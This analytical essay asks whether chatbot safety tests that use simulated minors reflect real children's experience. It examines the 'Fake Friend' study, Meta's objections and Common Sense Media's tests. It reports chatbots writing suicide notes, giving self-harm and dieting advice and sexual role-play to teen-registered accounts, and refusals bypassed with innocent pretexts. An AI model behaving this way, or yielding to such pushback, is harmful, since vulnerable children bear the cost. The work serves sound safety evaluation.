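# Do simulated minors show how chatbots treat real children?

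## What a test with a simulated minor is, and what it might be valid for

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI hold written conversations using a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible replies. Among 9- to 17-year-olds, 67% have used a chatbot, according to the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a testing group at the American watchdog Common Sense Media. Nearly one in five adolescents and young adults in the United States report turning to one for mental health advice or support, according to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026), a research review by Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues.

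How a chatbot responds to a child who mentions self-harm or wants to stop eating matters a good deal. Most of the public evidence about these responses comes from people pretending to be that child. A *simulated minor* is an adult, or another language model, that testers present to a chatbot as a user under 18. Whether real children would get the same answers is an open question, and American lawmakers are acting before it is resolved. Zuromski and colleagues observe that regulation is advancing faster than the evidence on what a safe conversation with a young user looks like.

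Testers do not put a distressed child in front of a chatbot, because such a test often succeeds when the chatbot does something harmful. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) showed its sample exchanges, some of which were sensitive, to parents instead of children. The researchers read UNICEF's guidance on AI for children as ruling out showing them to children at an early stage. Simulating a child is also quick. Studies with no human participants usually need no full ethics review, so one clinician with a laptop can run one.

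The other obstacle is access to real conversations, which the companies hold. Zuromski and colleagues, writing in August 2026, found that none of the evaluations built to imitate young people had examined real exchanges between young people and chatbots. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) says that checking its own simulated children properly would take a large collection of child–chatbot conversations, and that no such collection exists.

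### The parts of a test

The first part of a test with a simulated minor is the account, which sets the age the chatbot's maker believes the user to be. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, examined 25 of the most visited consumer chatbots. Fourteen required users to sign in, and only nine had any standard process for checking age, even counting entry of a date of birth. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, the psychiatrist Andrew Clark (2025) reports posing as three troubled teenagers with ten chatbots. Four made him affirm that he was 18 or older, then readily counselled him when he gave a much younger age in the chat.

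A chatbot may respond differently to an adult's account on which someone types "I'm 15" than to a 15-year-old's account. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT with extra safeguards, which the company switches on for users who state an age of 13 to 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the estimate draws on the account's age, the usual hours of activity, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. A later help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics that a user talks about. A tester's account that is two days old, active in office hours and used only to talk about suicide shares few of these characteristics with a schoolchild's account.

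Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents, and no parent received an alert. Alerts came only on accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. Accounts registered as belonging to adults never switched to the teen version, even after the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson objected that linking a parent takes several hours to take effect and that the testers had not waited long enough. Tom Siegel, who led the testing, answered that several accounts had passed that period and still produced no alert. This dispute is entirely about the accounts, but many academic tests don't use accounts at all. The researchers send their messages through an API, a programming interface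 that reaches the model directly and bypasses the consumer product's age estimates and parental alerts.

The next part of the test is the persona, an invented child with an age, a history and a problem. Clark wrote a 15-year-old girl with depression who had stopped leaving her bedroom, a 16-year-old boy in a manic episode and a 14-year-old boy in trouble with the law. Brewster and colleagues adapted validated teaching cases from medical education. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study of how child safety experts judge chatbot replies, based its personas on records of child abuse and neglect and on a memorial to children who died after harm on social media. These sources all lean towards cases that an adult noticed and recorded. A child whose problem nobody has identified may present quite differently, and she will not tell the chatbot a diagnosis.

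The tester writes the opening message in the persona's voice. Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2025), in *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, wrote questions about weight and eating for ten personas aged between 10 and 15, and checked the language with two readability formulas to ensure it was authentic. Those formulas use only sentence length and the number of syllables per word, so they can show that a 10-year-old could read the message but not that a 10-year-old would write it. The wording also determines how much the chatbot learns at the start. Some testers state the danger outright, but a real teenager may prefer *indirect disclosure*, which means revealing distress through hints, jokes or partial facts.

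Tests differ in how long the conversation continues after the first message. Most studies in the review by Zuromski and colleagues stop after one message and one reply. Murali and colleagues ran five turns. Clark talked to each chatbot for 15 to 30 minutes, pressed it to take a clear stance on each proposal, and praised it for being supportive. Such pressing is a form of *pushback*, a user's attempt to get past a refusal or limit by insisting, rephrasing or applying emotional pressure. Some children surely do the same. Others would accept the first refusal, close the app, or come back the next night with a different story, and a tester who always pushes will miss these behaviors.

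Chatbots change while testers are studying them. Sheen and colleagues collected their conversations with ChatGPT 3.5 and an early version of Claude in December 2023 and January 2024, and published them in December 2025. They thought Claude's answers grew more personable even while they were collecting the conversations. The version being tested includes any hidden instructions the model receives before the user's first message. A *teen-aware prompt* is a set of such instructions that tells the chatbot the user is a teenager and how to treat one. Testers who omit this prompt or write their own may be examining a chatbot that no teenager uses.

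Finally, someone has to decide which answers were bad. Clark invented the scenarios, played the teenagers and scored the replies himself. Brewster and colleagues had two paediatricians score transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them. Murali and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, for most of the scoring. Zuromski and colleagues point out that in nearly all this work, adults alone have defined what a good reply is. A scorer may give full marks to a reply for including a crisis line's number. But their review cites an interview study of adults who had used chatbots in a crisis, in which nobody reported calling a line the chatbot had recommended and some found the referral distressing. It is unknown whether teenagers react the same way.

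### Three ways to play a child

Testers fill the child's role with a fixed script, an adult improvising live, or a language model they have told to play a teenager. The first two are forms of *adult-authored persona*, a simulated minor whose profile and messages adults write. The third is a *model-simulated teen*.

Sheen and colleagues used a fixed script, pasting prepared questions into the chat box one after another. Every chatbot gets the same words, and anyone can repeat the test. But the simulated child doesn't respond to what the chatbot says. If the chatbot asks how long she has felt this way, the tester still pastes in the next prepared question.

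An adult who improvises, as Clark did, can answer that question, take offence or change the subject. But another psychiatrist would play the same girl differently, and someone looking for a failure may steer the conversation towards one without meaning to.

A minor simulated by a language model also reacts to the chatbot's replies. Murali and colleagues built four simulated minors, covering ages 6 to 17, by adjusting a model's settings. For the youngest, they raised the randomness of its word choice to make it more erratic, kept its messages short, and held its vocabulary near that of children in CHILDES, a database of recorded child speech. They claim "plausibility, not fidelity" for the result. The advantage of this method is scale. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used it to produce more than 32,000 conversations. The risk is that different language models may represent teenagers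 in the same inaccurate way.

### Four kinds of validity

Psychologists cannot observe intelligence or depression directly, so they test for them indirectly. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) traces the classical vocabulary for judging such tests to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply it to tests of language models, which they divide into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In a test with a simulated minor, the phenomenon is the chatbot's safety for children in distress, the task is a conversation with the simulated minor, the metric is usually the share of replies that a scorer marks as failures, and the claim is what the testers tell the public.

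| Kind of validity | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The test measures the thing it is supposed to measure. | A "teen safety" score reflects protection of teenagers, and a chatbot cannot earn it by refusing every question. |
| Content | The test covers all the important parts of the subject. | A test on eating disorders includes the child who hides her meals as well as the child who asks for a diet. |
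| Criterion | Scores agree with an independent measure of the same thing. | Chatbots that fail simulated minors more often also fail real ones more often. |
| Ecological | Behaviour in the test matches behaviour in the setting that the test stands for. | A chatbot that answers a tester's script safely also answers a 14-year-old safely on her own phone at midnight. |

Construct validity is the broadest of these, and evidence for the other kinds also counts as evidence for it. Criterion validity is the hardest to establish here because it requires real conversations for comparison. One possible source is *donated logs*, conversations that young users export and give to researchers with consent. Tests with simulated minors are not unusually weak by the standards of the field. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks,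 and that about 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

### Three kinds of claim

How much validity a test needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. A *possibility claim* is that a chatbot can give a harmful answer to a user presented as a child. One transcript is enough to establish this, even if the conversation was atypical, as long as the answer is really harmful, which is a matter of construct validity. For the claim to apply to real children, a child must also be able to reach that chatbot and write something similar.

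A *rate claim* is the claim that a chatbot gives harmful answers in a stated share of conversations, and it is much harder to support. Suppose real conversations fall into several types, where type *k* makes up a share *q*ₖ of all conversations and the chatbot gives harmful answers in a share *f*ₖ of that type. The true rate is the sum of *q*ₖ × *f*ₖ over all types. A tester can get the *q*ₖ wrong by choosing an unrepresentative mix of conversations, which is a failure of content validity. A tester can also get the *f*ₖ wrong because the chatbot treats a simulated minor differently from a real child, which is a failure of ecological validity.

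Clark's figures show how much the endorsement rate depends on which proposals are tested. He reports that his chatbots endorsed harmful or unwise proposals in 19 of 60 cases, or 32% (the counts in his tables add up to 20). Nine of the ten chatbots endorsed the depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month, and none endorsed the manic boy's plan to try cocaine. Without the bedroom plan, the rate falls to about a fifth. Both rates describe the test accurately, but neither measures how often teenagers who use these chatbots receive such an endorsement.

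A *comparison claim* is that one chatbot, version or setting is safer than another. It can hold even when the test is quite unrealistic, provided that the lack of realism affects both sides alike. Otherwise, the test can rank them wrongly. Suppose chatbot A fails 5% of children who state their distress plainly and 50% of those who hint, while chatbot B fails 20% and 40%. A test with equal numbers of each puts A ahead, with a failure rate of 27.5% against 30%. But if nine in ten real children hint, B is safer, at 38% against 45.5%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a failure rate is an estimate of some underlying quantity, and that comparing two of them makes sense only when the quantities are comparable and the tests measure them validly.

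A single project often makes more than one of these claims. "Fake Friend", in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as a 13-year-old, offers both transcripts and a percentage. Murali and colleagues defend their simulated children by arguing that a model that fails a merely plausible child is a concern, which suits a possibility claim. But they also rank four models by average score, with GPT-5 ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.777 to 0.762 on a scale from 0 to 1, and plausibility alone cannot justify a ranking that depends on such a small difference.

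### Harmful help and missed risk

"Failure" also covers two different events. In *harmful help*, the chatbot supplies dangerous advice or encouragement. In *missed risk*, it does not notice or act on a sign of danger. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* makes much the same distinction, between directly assisting harmful behaviour and passively endorsing it by failing to intervene.

Clark's headline figure of 32% counts only harmful help, since he scored a chatbot as failing when it expressed explicit support. It leaves out missed risks, such as one he noted in passing: six of the ten chatbots never suggested that the 14-year-old boy turn to an adult after a teacher asked him on a date. A chatbot can also miss a risk and give harmful help in the same conversation. Three encouraged the depressed girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity", apparently without grasping that she meant suicide.

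The distinction between harmful help and missed risk matters for realism because the two failures probably depend on the user in different ways. A tester can provoke harmful help by asking for it. Whether a chatbot misses a risk depends on how the warning sign appears, so a realistic test depends on whether an adult or a model can hint the way a teenager does. Zuromski and colleagues also document the opposite fault, which neither term covers, where chatbots refuse harmless questions about suicide and so turn away someone who might have accepted help.

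### The main positions

People who trust simulated minors think that a chatbot which fails a believable invented child has failed, whoever was typing. Sceptics think that scripted distress, fresh accounts and persistent pushing produce answers that few real children would see. Some sceptics also suspect that the tests make chatbots look too safe, because testers speak more plainly than teenagers do. A third group accepts the tests as evidence that a chatbot can give a particular kind of answer, but wants evidence from real young users before believing a rate or a ranking.

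## The case for trusting simulated minors

People who trust simulated minors argue that a chatbot's reply depends only on the message it receives and some data about the account. If an adult sends the same message as a child, from the same kind of account, the chatbot has no way to treat the adult differently. This argument does not assume that an adult can think or feel like a troubled 13-year-old.

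### The same text gets the same range of answers

A language model writes its reply one word, or part of a word, at a time. It uses the hidden instructions, the conversation so far and the latest message to calculate a probability for every possible next word. Software then picks a word at random, favouring the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Because of the random picking, the same question can get a refusal on Monday and a dangerous answer on Tuesday. The probabilities themselves depend only on the input. Write *x* for everything the chatbot receives and *r* for a possible reply. Then

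P(*r* | *x*, a child is typing) = P(*r* | *x*, an adult is typing) = P(*r* | *x*).

Two people who send the same *x* may get different replies, but only by luck, and over many tries the luck evens out.

A sceptic therefore has to name something in *x* that a real child would have changed, such as the wording, the order of the messages or the history of the account. Objecting that the tester was a calm 45-year-old reading from a list isn't enough. If nothing in *x* would differ, the tester has correctly measured the chatbot's response to that conversation, though this doesn't show how many children have such conversations.

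The argument holds exactly for a single message from a matching account. It gets weaker as the conversation grows, because *x* then includes everything the user has written so far. If a girl would close the app at the first refusal, the chatbot's answer to a tester's second message doesn't show how it treats her. Spoken conversations are also harder to match, because a voice gives clues to the speaker's age. Companies have been adding to *x* too. OpenAI, for example, now estimates users' ages, so a tester who wants the same *x* as a teenager must match more than the words.

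None of this much weakens a claim about what could happen, which requires only that some child could send the same input. Many test messages are a single plain sentence that some 13-year-old would plausibly type.

The randomness also gives testers a reason to send the same message repeatedly. If a chatbot answers a message harmfully 5% of the time, a single try will probably miss the problem, but 20 tries have a 64% chance of catching it. Even after 20 safe answers in a row, the rate of harmful answers could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

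### Why not use real children?

If a researcher gave a depressed 13-year-old a chatbot to find out whether it would encourage her to hurt herself, the researcher would have to step in as soon as it did, which would end the conversation under study. Parental consent wouldn't justify the experiment. A parent can reasonably agree to an interview about chatbots, but not to a test of whether a chatbot will harm their daughter.

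Simulating a child lets researchers test a chatbot without putting a real child at risk or using anyone's personal data. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason for its approach. The researchers, from Singapore's media and technology regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI, had a language model play six people in suicidal crisis, two of them teenagers, in 960 conversations. They used the chatbots' public interfaces, so they didn't need the companies' cooperation, which matters to a regulator that wants to examine a product against its maker's wishes.

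The ethical argument rules out experiments on distressed children, but its supporters sometimes overlook that it doesn't rule out studying donated logs or make a simulation more accurate. Liao and colleagues write that their personas only approximate real users.

Simulation also allows comparisons that real users could not provide. Mock and colleagues copied conversations at the point where the chatbot offered help, then had the simulated teenager accept in one copy and decline in the other, which no real teenager could do. However, other researchers need a test's materials to repeat it, and some materials are too sensitive to publish. Mock and colleagues withhold their full scenarios because some contain requests for suicide methods or disclosures of abuse, and Liao and colleagues release their data only to verified researchers.

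Simulated minors are most useful for comparing chatbots when the differences are large. Liao and colleagues found at least five instances of harmful behaviour by the chatbot in 92.5% of conversations with a "therapist" character on Character.AI, and in 10.0% of those with Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose model. Unrealistic personas could easily reverse a gap of two or three points, but this gap would reverse only if real users drew very different behaviour from both products. There is much less support for ranking Claude Sonnet 5 above GPT-5.5, because the gap is smaller (10.0% against 16.7%).

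### The "Fake Friend" study

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* shows how much this kind of test can establish and how easily people can read too much into it. The Center, which campaigns against online hate and disinformation, ran the tests from 2 to 4 July 2025 and published the results that August. All the results are for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's free plan at the time.

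The researchers invented three 13-year-olds in the United States. Bridget is depressed and has suicidal thoughts, Sophie is fixated on losing weight, and Brad wants to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. Each had a live ChatGPT account with a date of birth that made the user 13. ChatGPT didn't check the date or ask for evidence of a parent's consent.

The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each persona, drawing on earlier research and self-harm forums for Bridget's. They worked through each list in a recorded conversation of up to two hours. When ChatGPT refused a request, they gave an innocent reason for it, and they report that this easily got past the refusal. They also followed ChatGPT's suggestions for continuing when they thought new harmful content might follow.

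Bridget received advice on self-harm within two minutes and suicide notes addressed to her family and friends after 72 minutes. Sophie received a dangerously restrictive diet plan after 20 minutes and advice on hiding her eating from her family after 25. Across the three accounts, 45 of the 60 prompts drew a harmful answer.

Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center, told Vilcarino (2025), in *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis*, that "we weren't trying to trick ChatGPT". That is a fair description of most of the prompts, which are short, direct questions, but less so of the conversations as a whole, in which the researchers persisted after refusals and chose the directions that looked most likely to end badly. Researchers looking for faults should do this, but the resulting conversations can't show how often a chat with a girl like Bridget would go the same way without someone steering it towards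 harm.

In the second stage, the researchers sent each of the 60 prompts through the API 20 times. They judged 638 of the 1,200 responses harmful, which gave the well-known figure of 53%.

| Topic | Responses | Judged harmful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 400 | 176 | 44% |
| Eating disorders | 400 | 264 | 66% |
| Substance abuse | 400 | 198 | 50% |
| All | 1,200 | 638 | 53% |

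The Center's own researchers scored the responses by hand. They marked a response as harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. The Center does not describe any clinical review of the labels or report how often the scorers agreed. Its definition covers help that could cause harm but largely ignores failures to notice risk, so a bland answer to a worrying question counts as a success. The scorers also recorded that 297 of the 638 harmful answers invited the user to continue.

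Journalists have independently checked part of the first stage. O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, report that the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations with the invented teenagers. ChatGPT typically gave a warning first and frequently offered useful information such as a crisis line, but it then produced detailed, personal plans for drug use, severe dieting or self-injury. The journalists also noticed that ChatGPT seemed to ignore the date of birth on Brad's account and the clues to his age in his messages. Their review is good evidence that the live conversations went as the Center described, but it didn't cover the labels on the 1,200 responses.

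### The 1,200 responses did not go to a 13-year-old

The Center's account of the second stage gives the model's name and randomness setting. It mentions no persona, no date of birth and no instruction telling the model that the user was a child. A message sent through the API doesn't come from Bridget's account, so it would not have included her registered age.

That leaves the wording of the 60 prompts, which the Center printed in full. Only one gives an age, and it refers to a 13-year-old in the third person. Eight more mention school, parents or being underage, which suggests a young user. The other 51 could have come from an adult, and they account for 1,020 of the 1,200 responses.

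So the 53% describes how GPT-4o answered an unidentified person. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's publicity made this unclear. *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) goes straight from describing the three simulated teenagers to stating that "we repeated each test 20 times using the API". The researchers repeated the list of prompts without the simulated teenagers. The headline on Vilcarino's article in *Education Week* added to the confusion by stating that researchers had posed as a teen in crisis and that "AI Gave Them Harmful Advice Half the Time".

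The omission could matter a great deal. When Mock and colleagues gave 18 chatbots a teen-aware prompt in 2026, the overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%. Their prompt did more than state the user's age, so the drop can't be attributed to age alone.

In July 2025 the API test may have understated the risk to teenagers. ChatGPT did worse on the live teen accounts than through the API, where only 36 of the 60 prompts ever drew a harmful answer, even with 20 tries at each. The Center for Countering Digital Hate suggests that hidden instructions in the ChatGPT app may have made the model more compliant. A simpler possible explanation is that the live conversations had a history and the researchers could argue with a refusal, while each API prompt had to succeed by itself. In either case, these figures give no sign that registering as a 13-year-old gave Bridget much protection. A defender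 of the study can fairly say that the live accounts are the evidence about teenagers, and that their results look worse than the headline figure.

### How precise is 53%?

The 1,200 responses are not independent, because each prompt appears 20 times. A model that refuses a question once will probably refuse it again, so the twentieth answer adds little to the first nineteen. The margin of error on 53% is therefore wider than the 3 or so percentage points either way that 1,200 independent responses would give.

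Statisticians allow for this with a *design effect*, the factor by which repetition shrinks the useful size of a sample. With *m* repeats of each prompt and a correlation of *ρ* between them, it is

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

A correlation of 0 means that one answer to a prompt doesn't help predict the next, and a correlation of 1 means that all 20 answers are the same. If we assume a middle value of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 1,200 responses then carry as much information as about 114 independent ones (1,200 ÷ 10.5), and the margin of error grows to about 9 points.

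The Center's own figures imply that even this is too generous. Since 24 of the prompts never drew a harmful response, all 638 harmful responses came from the other 36. Those 36 prompts drew 720 responses, of which 89% were harmful. If each prompt drew harmful responses at exactly that rate, the correlation would be about 0.75, and any variation in the rate would raise it.

| Correlation among repeats | Equivalent independent responses | Margin of error |
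|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | ±3 points |
| 0.5 (assumed) | 114 | ±9 points |
| 0.75 (lowest value that fits the Center's figures) | 79 | ±11 points |
| 1 | 60 | ±13 points |

The differences between topics are even less certain, because each topic has only 20 prompts. If the correlation within each prompt is 0.75, the 22-point gap between eating disorders and self-harm has a margin of about 26 points, so the study doesn't establish that ChatGPT was worse on eating disorders. The Center also concludes that ChatGPT had not improved since 2023, when its earlier study found harmful responses to 41% of eating-disorder prompts. That comparison would need the same prompts and scoring in both years, and the 2025 figure alone has a margin of about 18 points.

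The repetition still makes the 53% accurate to within 2 points as a measure of how GPT-4o answered these particular 60 prompts. It also shows that the failures were not flukes. Only 82 of the 720 responses to the 36 failing prompts were harmless, so at most eight of those prompts could have drawn harmless responses half the time or more. At least 28 therefore drew harmful responses more than half the time.

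All the wider margins are valid only if the researchers drew their prompts at random from some larger collection, but they wrote the prompts themselves to reflect the known interests and behaviour of vulnerable teenagers. The list includes requests that no responsible adult would grant, along with a question about foods that relieve stress and another about whether skin-picking slows healing. The rate would have been lower with more questions like these two and higher with more of those requests, and no margin of error accounts for the researchers' choice of mix.

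The overall rate of harmful answers depends heavily on how many of teenagers' messages on these subjects resemble the Center's prompts. In an invented example, messages that resemble the prompts get harmful answers 53% of the time, and the rest get them 2% of the time. The overall rate is then under 5% if 5% of messages resemble the prompts, and 27.5% if half do. The Center's data are equally compatible with both rates because they contain no information about what teenagers send.

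### What the study supports

"Fake Friend" is strong evidence that ChatGPT can give seriously harmful answers to children. In July 2025, it gave such answers to users whose accounts gave their age as 13, in response to sentences that a 13-year-old could write. The argument from identical input applies well here because the accounts were ordinary free ones that any child could have opened. Someone might dispute whether a particular response was harmful, but it would be hard to defend writing a suicide note for a user presented as a depressed 13-year-old girl.

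The Center went beyond this when it presented its results as proof that safety systems "fail at scale". That is a claim about the rate of failure, and the study can't support it for teenagers in general. The large sample has no age attached, the live sample consists of three conversations that researchers steered, and neither reflects the mix of messages that children send. The study also can't show how products compare, because the Center tested only one company's chatbot.

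ChatGPT has also changed since then. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, age estimation in January 2026 and ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. It designed its protections for under-18s to reduce exposure to depictions of self-harm and content promoting unhealthy dieting, among other things. With the teen version, OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders for parents with linked accounts. It has also begun publishing results from its own tests of how its models treat under-18s.

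ABC News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (2026) reports that the company still estimates ages without verifying them. But a new account for Sophie, registered with the same age, would now go into the teen version, with a sensitive-content filter that she couldn't switch off. The July 2025 results don't show how that version would answer her, but the Center published its prompts, so anyone can find out by sending them again from a teen account. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran its own prompts before and after the August launch and found that some of the advertised protections worked and others failed.

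## The case that simulated minors give the wrong answer

Critics of simulated minors disagree about which way the tests go wrong. Companies whose chatbots do badly tend to say that testers create the danger by asking outright for things few children ask for, and by asking again when the chatbot refuses. Some psychiatrists and child-safety researchers suspect that the tests understate the danger, because a chatbot that responds well when a tester states a problem plainly may miss the same problem when a real teenager only hints at it. Both objections are compatible with the argument from identical input, because they claim that real children send different messages from testers.

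### Testers who are looking for a failure

A campaign group gets little attention for reporting that a chatbot gave 60 safe answers. Even an honest group therefore has good reason to pick the requests most likely to go wrong, keep going after a refusal and put the worst replies on the first page.

Persistence alone can greatly inflate a failure rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that every attempt at a request has a 20% chance of getting a harmful answer, regardless of earlier attempts. A child who gives up after one refusal has a 20% chance of getting a harmful answer, while a tester who tries up to five times has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵). If one child in ten tries as many times as the tester and the rest try once, about 25% of children would get a harmful answer.

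Meta made this objection in April 2025. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) described hundreds of test conversations with the company's chatbots, which took part in sexual role-play even on accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The dispute over method is the same as for self-harm. A Meta spokesman called the use the reporters described "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and spoke of people who "spend hours manipulating our products into extreme use cases". The Journal's account gives him some support, because the chatbot often refused or changed the subject, and the reporters got past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene.

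According to Dataconomy's *Meta AI caught in unsafe conversations with underage users* (2025), Meta also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses that users under 18 received over 30 days from Meta AI and AI Studio, Meta's tool for building chatbot characters. That is one reply in 5,000, and it comes from real young users rather than simulated ones. But Meta divided by all replies, presumably including help with homework, while the Journal's reporters set out to have romantic conversations. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 answers a message inviting romantic role-play, and that only those replies ever turn sexual. An overall rate of 0.02% would then mean that 20% of the replies to those messages are sexual. Meta's figure and the Journal's transcripts can therefore both be accurate. The figure also depends on how well Meta detects sexual content and on which users it knows to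 be under 18.

Other companies have been less combative. ParentsTogether Action (2025), an American parents' group, had adults talk to 50 Character.AI chatbots for 50 hours on accounts registered to children, and logged 669 harmful interactions. Newser's *AI Celeb Chatbots Engaged in Risky Chats With Teens* covers the part of the test involving imitation celebrities. It reports that Character.AI said it had removed those user-made chatbots, and argued that the test accounts should have triggered its extra protections for minors. That objection is to the accounts, not the conversations. OpenAI didn't dispute the findings of "Fake Friend". O'Brien and Ortutay quote it as saying it was focused on "getting these kinds of scenarios right".

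### What the testers say in reply

Testers mostly defend persistence as part of the job. The Wall Street Journal compares its tactics to red-teaming, in which companies attack their own products to find weaknesses, and reports that Meta's safety staff had reached many of the same conclusions. One employee wrote in an internal note that the chatbot would break its rules "within a few prompts" even when the user claimed to be 13, which is hard to reconcile with hours of manipulation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate likewise says it received harmful answers within minutes of "simple interactions". When a chatbot refused, the center's researchers said the information was for a presentation or a friend, excuses a 13-year-old could also think of.

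Meta has also found simulated minors useful. eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* describes contractors who opened dummy accounts on rival chatbots, sent them prompts and logged the replies in spreadsheets. One round, which ended in August 2025, involved more than 45,000 prompts. Some read like messages from young people in distress, including one from a teenager hiding bulimia. Meta defended the project as safety work. A company that uses such prompts to find weaknesses can consistently deny that they show how often children encounter those weaknesses, but it can't easily dismiss the whole method as hypothetical.

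Some failures don't depend on the tester's persistence. Newser reports that the people who tested Character.AI's celebrity chatbots admit they sometimes pushed boundaries, but say that in some cases the chatbot made sexual advances without any prompting. Testers could make this argument much less contentious by publishing separate failure rates for the chatbot's first reply and for its replies after pushback.

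They also point out that the companies could end the argument themselves. In *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, Torney (2025), who directs the watchdog's AI programmes, told the US Senate that companies don't disclose how often dangerous material gets through their filters. He added that the watchdog's risk assessments technically break the terms of service of nearly every major platform it examines, and that OpenAI's policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing". The companies may choose not to enforce such rules against a charity, but they could close an account halfway through a test. That risk probably discourages testers from spending months building a realistic history on one account, and so contributes to their use of the new, hurried accounts that critics find unconvincing.

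Another common reply from companies is that they have already fixed the problem, which testers can partly check. In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, Torney (2025) says that Meta repeatedly claimed to have dealt with the faults his organisation had found, yet the organisation's testers still got harmful responses about disordered eating from Meta AI on 12 September 2025. He adds that *The Washington Post* reviewed the organisation's earlier tests and independently corroborated many of the results.

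None of these replies shows how many children get such answers, and on that point Meta's complaint stands.

### Teenagers who never say it outright

A tester with limited time to check whether a chatbot recognises self-harm has good reason to mention it directly, but a 14-year-old may avoid doing so because she is ashamed, afraid that someone will tell her parents, or unsure whether anything is wrong. She may instead ask about something related, see how the chatbot responds, go back to her chemistry homework and return to the subject three weeks later. If many teenagers behave like this, tests that use plain statements cover only the easiest cases. Those tests may also become easier over time, because companies can train their models to handle the statements that testers are known to use.

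In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), Common Sense Media tried to go beyond the easy cases, working with psychiatrists at Brainstorm, a mental health laboratory at Stanford's medical school. The researchers tested four chatbots as they stood in autumn 2025. The testing took four months and thousands of exchanges, according to Klein's *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025).

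| Chatbot | Version | Account |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-5 | Teen, with parental controls |
| Claude | Sonnet 4.5 | No teen protections, because Anthropic admits only adults |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash | Teen, with parental supervision |
| Meta AI | Llama 4 | Teen |

The scenarios covered 13 conditions, including eating disorders, self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The testers sent single messages that stated a problem clearly and held longer conversations in which symptoms came out gradually. They judged replies by a "duty of care", which required the chatbot to consider that the user might be in danger and to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. A reply could therefore fail by missing a risk as well as by giving harmful help.

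The chatbots did well on single, explicit messages. When a tester wrote that she was thinking of killing herself, they generally took it seriously, gave a crisis line and encouraged her to tell a trusted adult. All four had improved on earlier versions. In tests that Torney says his organisation published that August, Meta AI intervened appropriately in only about one in five conversations whose prompts clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm. Either Meta improved it quickly or the two sets of prompts differed.

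The chatbots did worse in longer conversations. When a tester told Meta AI that she sometimes threw up after eating, it recognised a possible eating disorder but dropped the idea as soon as she said she only had an upset stomach. After a tester described weight loss, pain after meals and a sister who had noticed the trips to the bathroom, Gemini agreed that the sister was being unreasonable. Claude was better than the others at connecting scattered signs and harder to distract, but it also spent some time on digestive trouble before raising a more serious possibility.

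Common Sense Media prints two contrasting ChatGPT responses side by side. When the user said plainly that she was cutting herself, ChatGPT responded with sympathy, two crisis lines and advice to tell an adult. In a longer conversation, a tester mentioned scratching as a way to cope and asked how to hide the scars for swim team, and ChatGPT recommended products from a pharmacy.

These two conversations don't show that length caused the failure, because the second was both longer and less explicitly worded. Testers could separate the effects of length and wording by sending the plain statement late in a long conversation and the hint at the start of a new one. The first message also wasn't entirely isolated, because ChatGPT's reply refers to a county where the user had earlier mentioned living. The Common Sense Media web version of the assessment describes the decline in long conversations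 as significant, but illustrates it with examples and gives no failure rate for either kind of test.

The explanations are tentative too. The assessment suggests that chatbots process each message "somewhat independently", which can't be literally true of a model that receives the whole conversation before every reply. Torney suggests that a growing conversation crowds out the safety instructions. Other testers have seen something similar. In Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026), a test that wasn't about minors, chatbots at first discouraged the user from abruptly stopping medication, but two characters eventually supported coming off antidepressants under their supervision.

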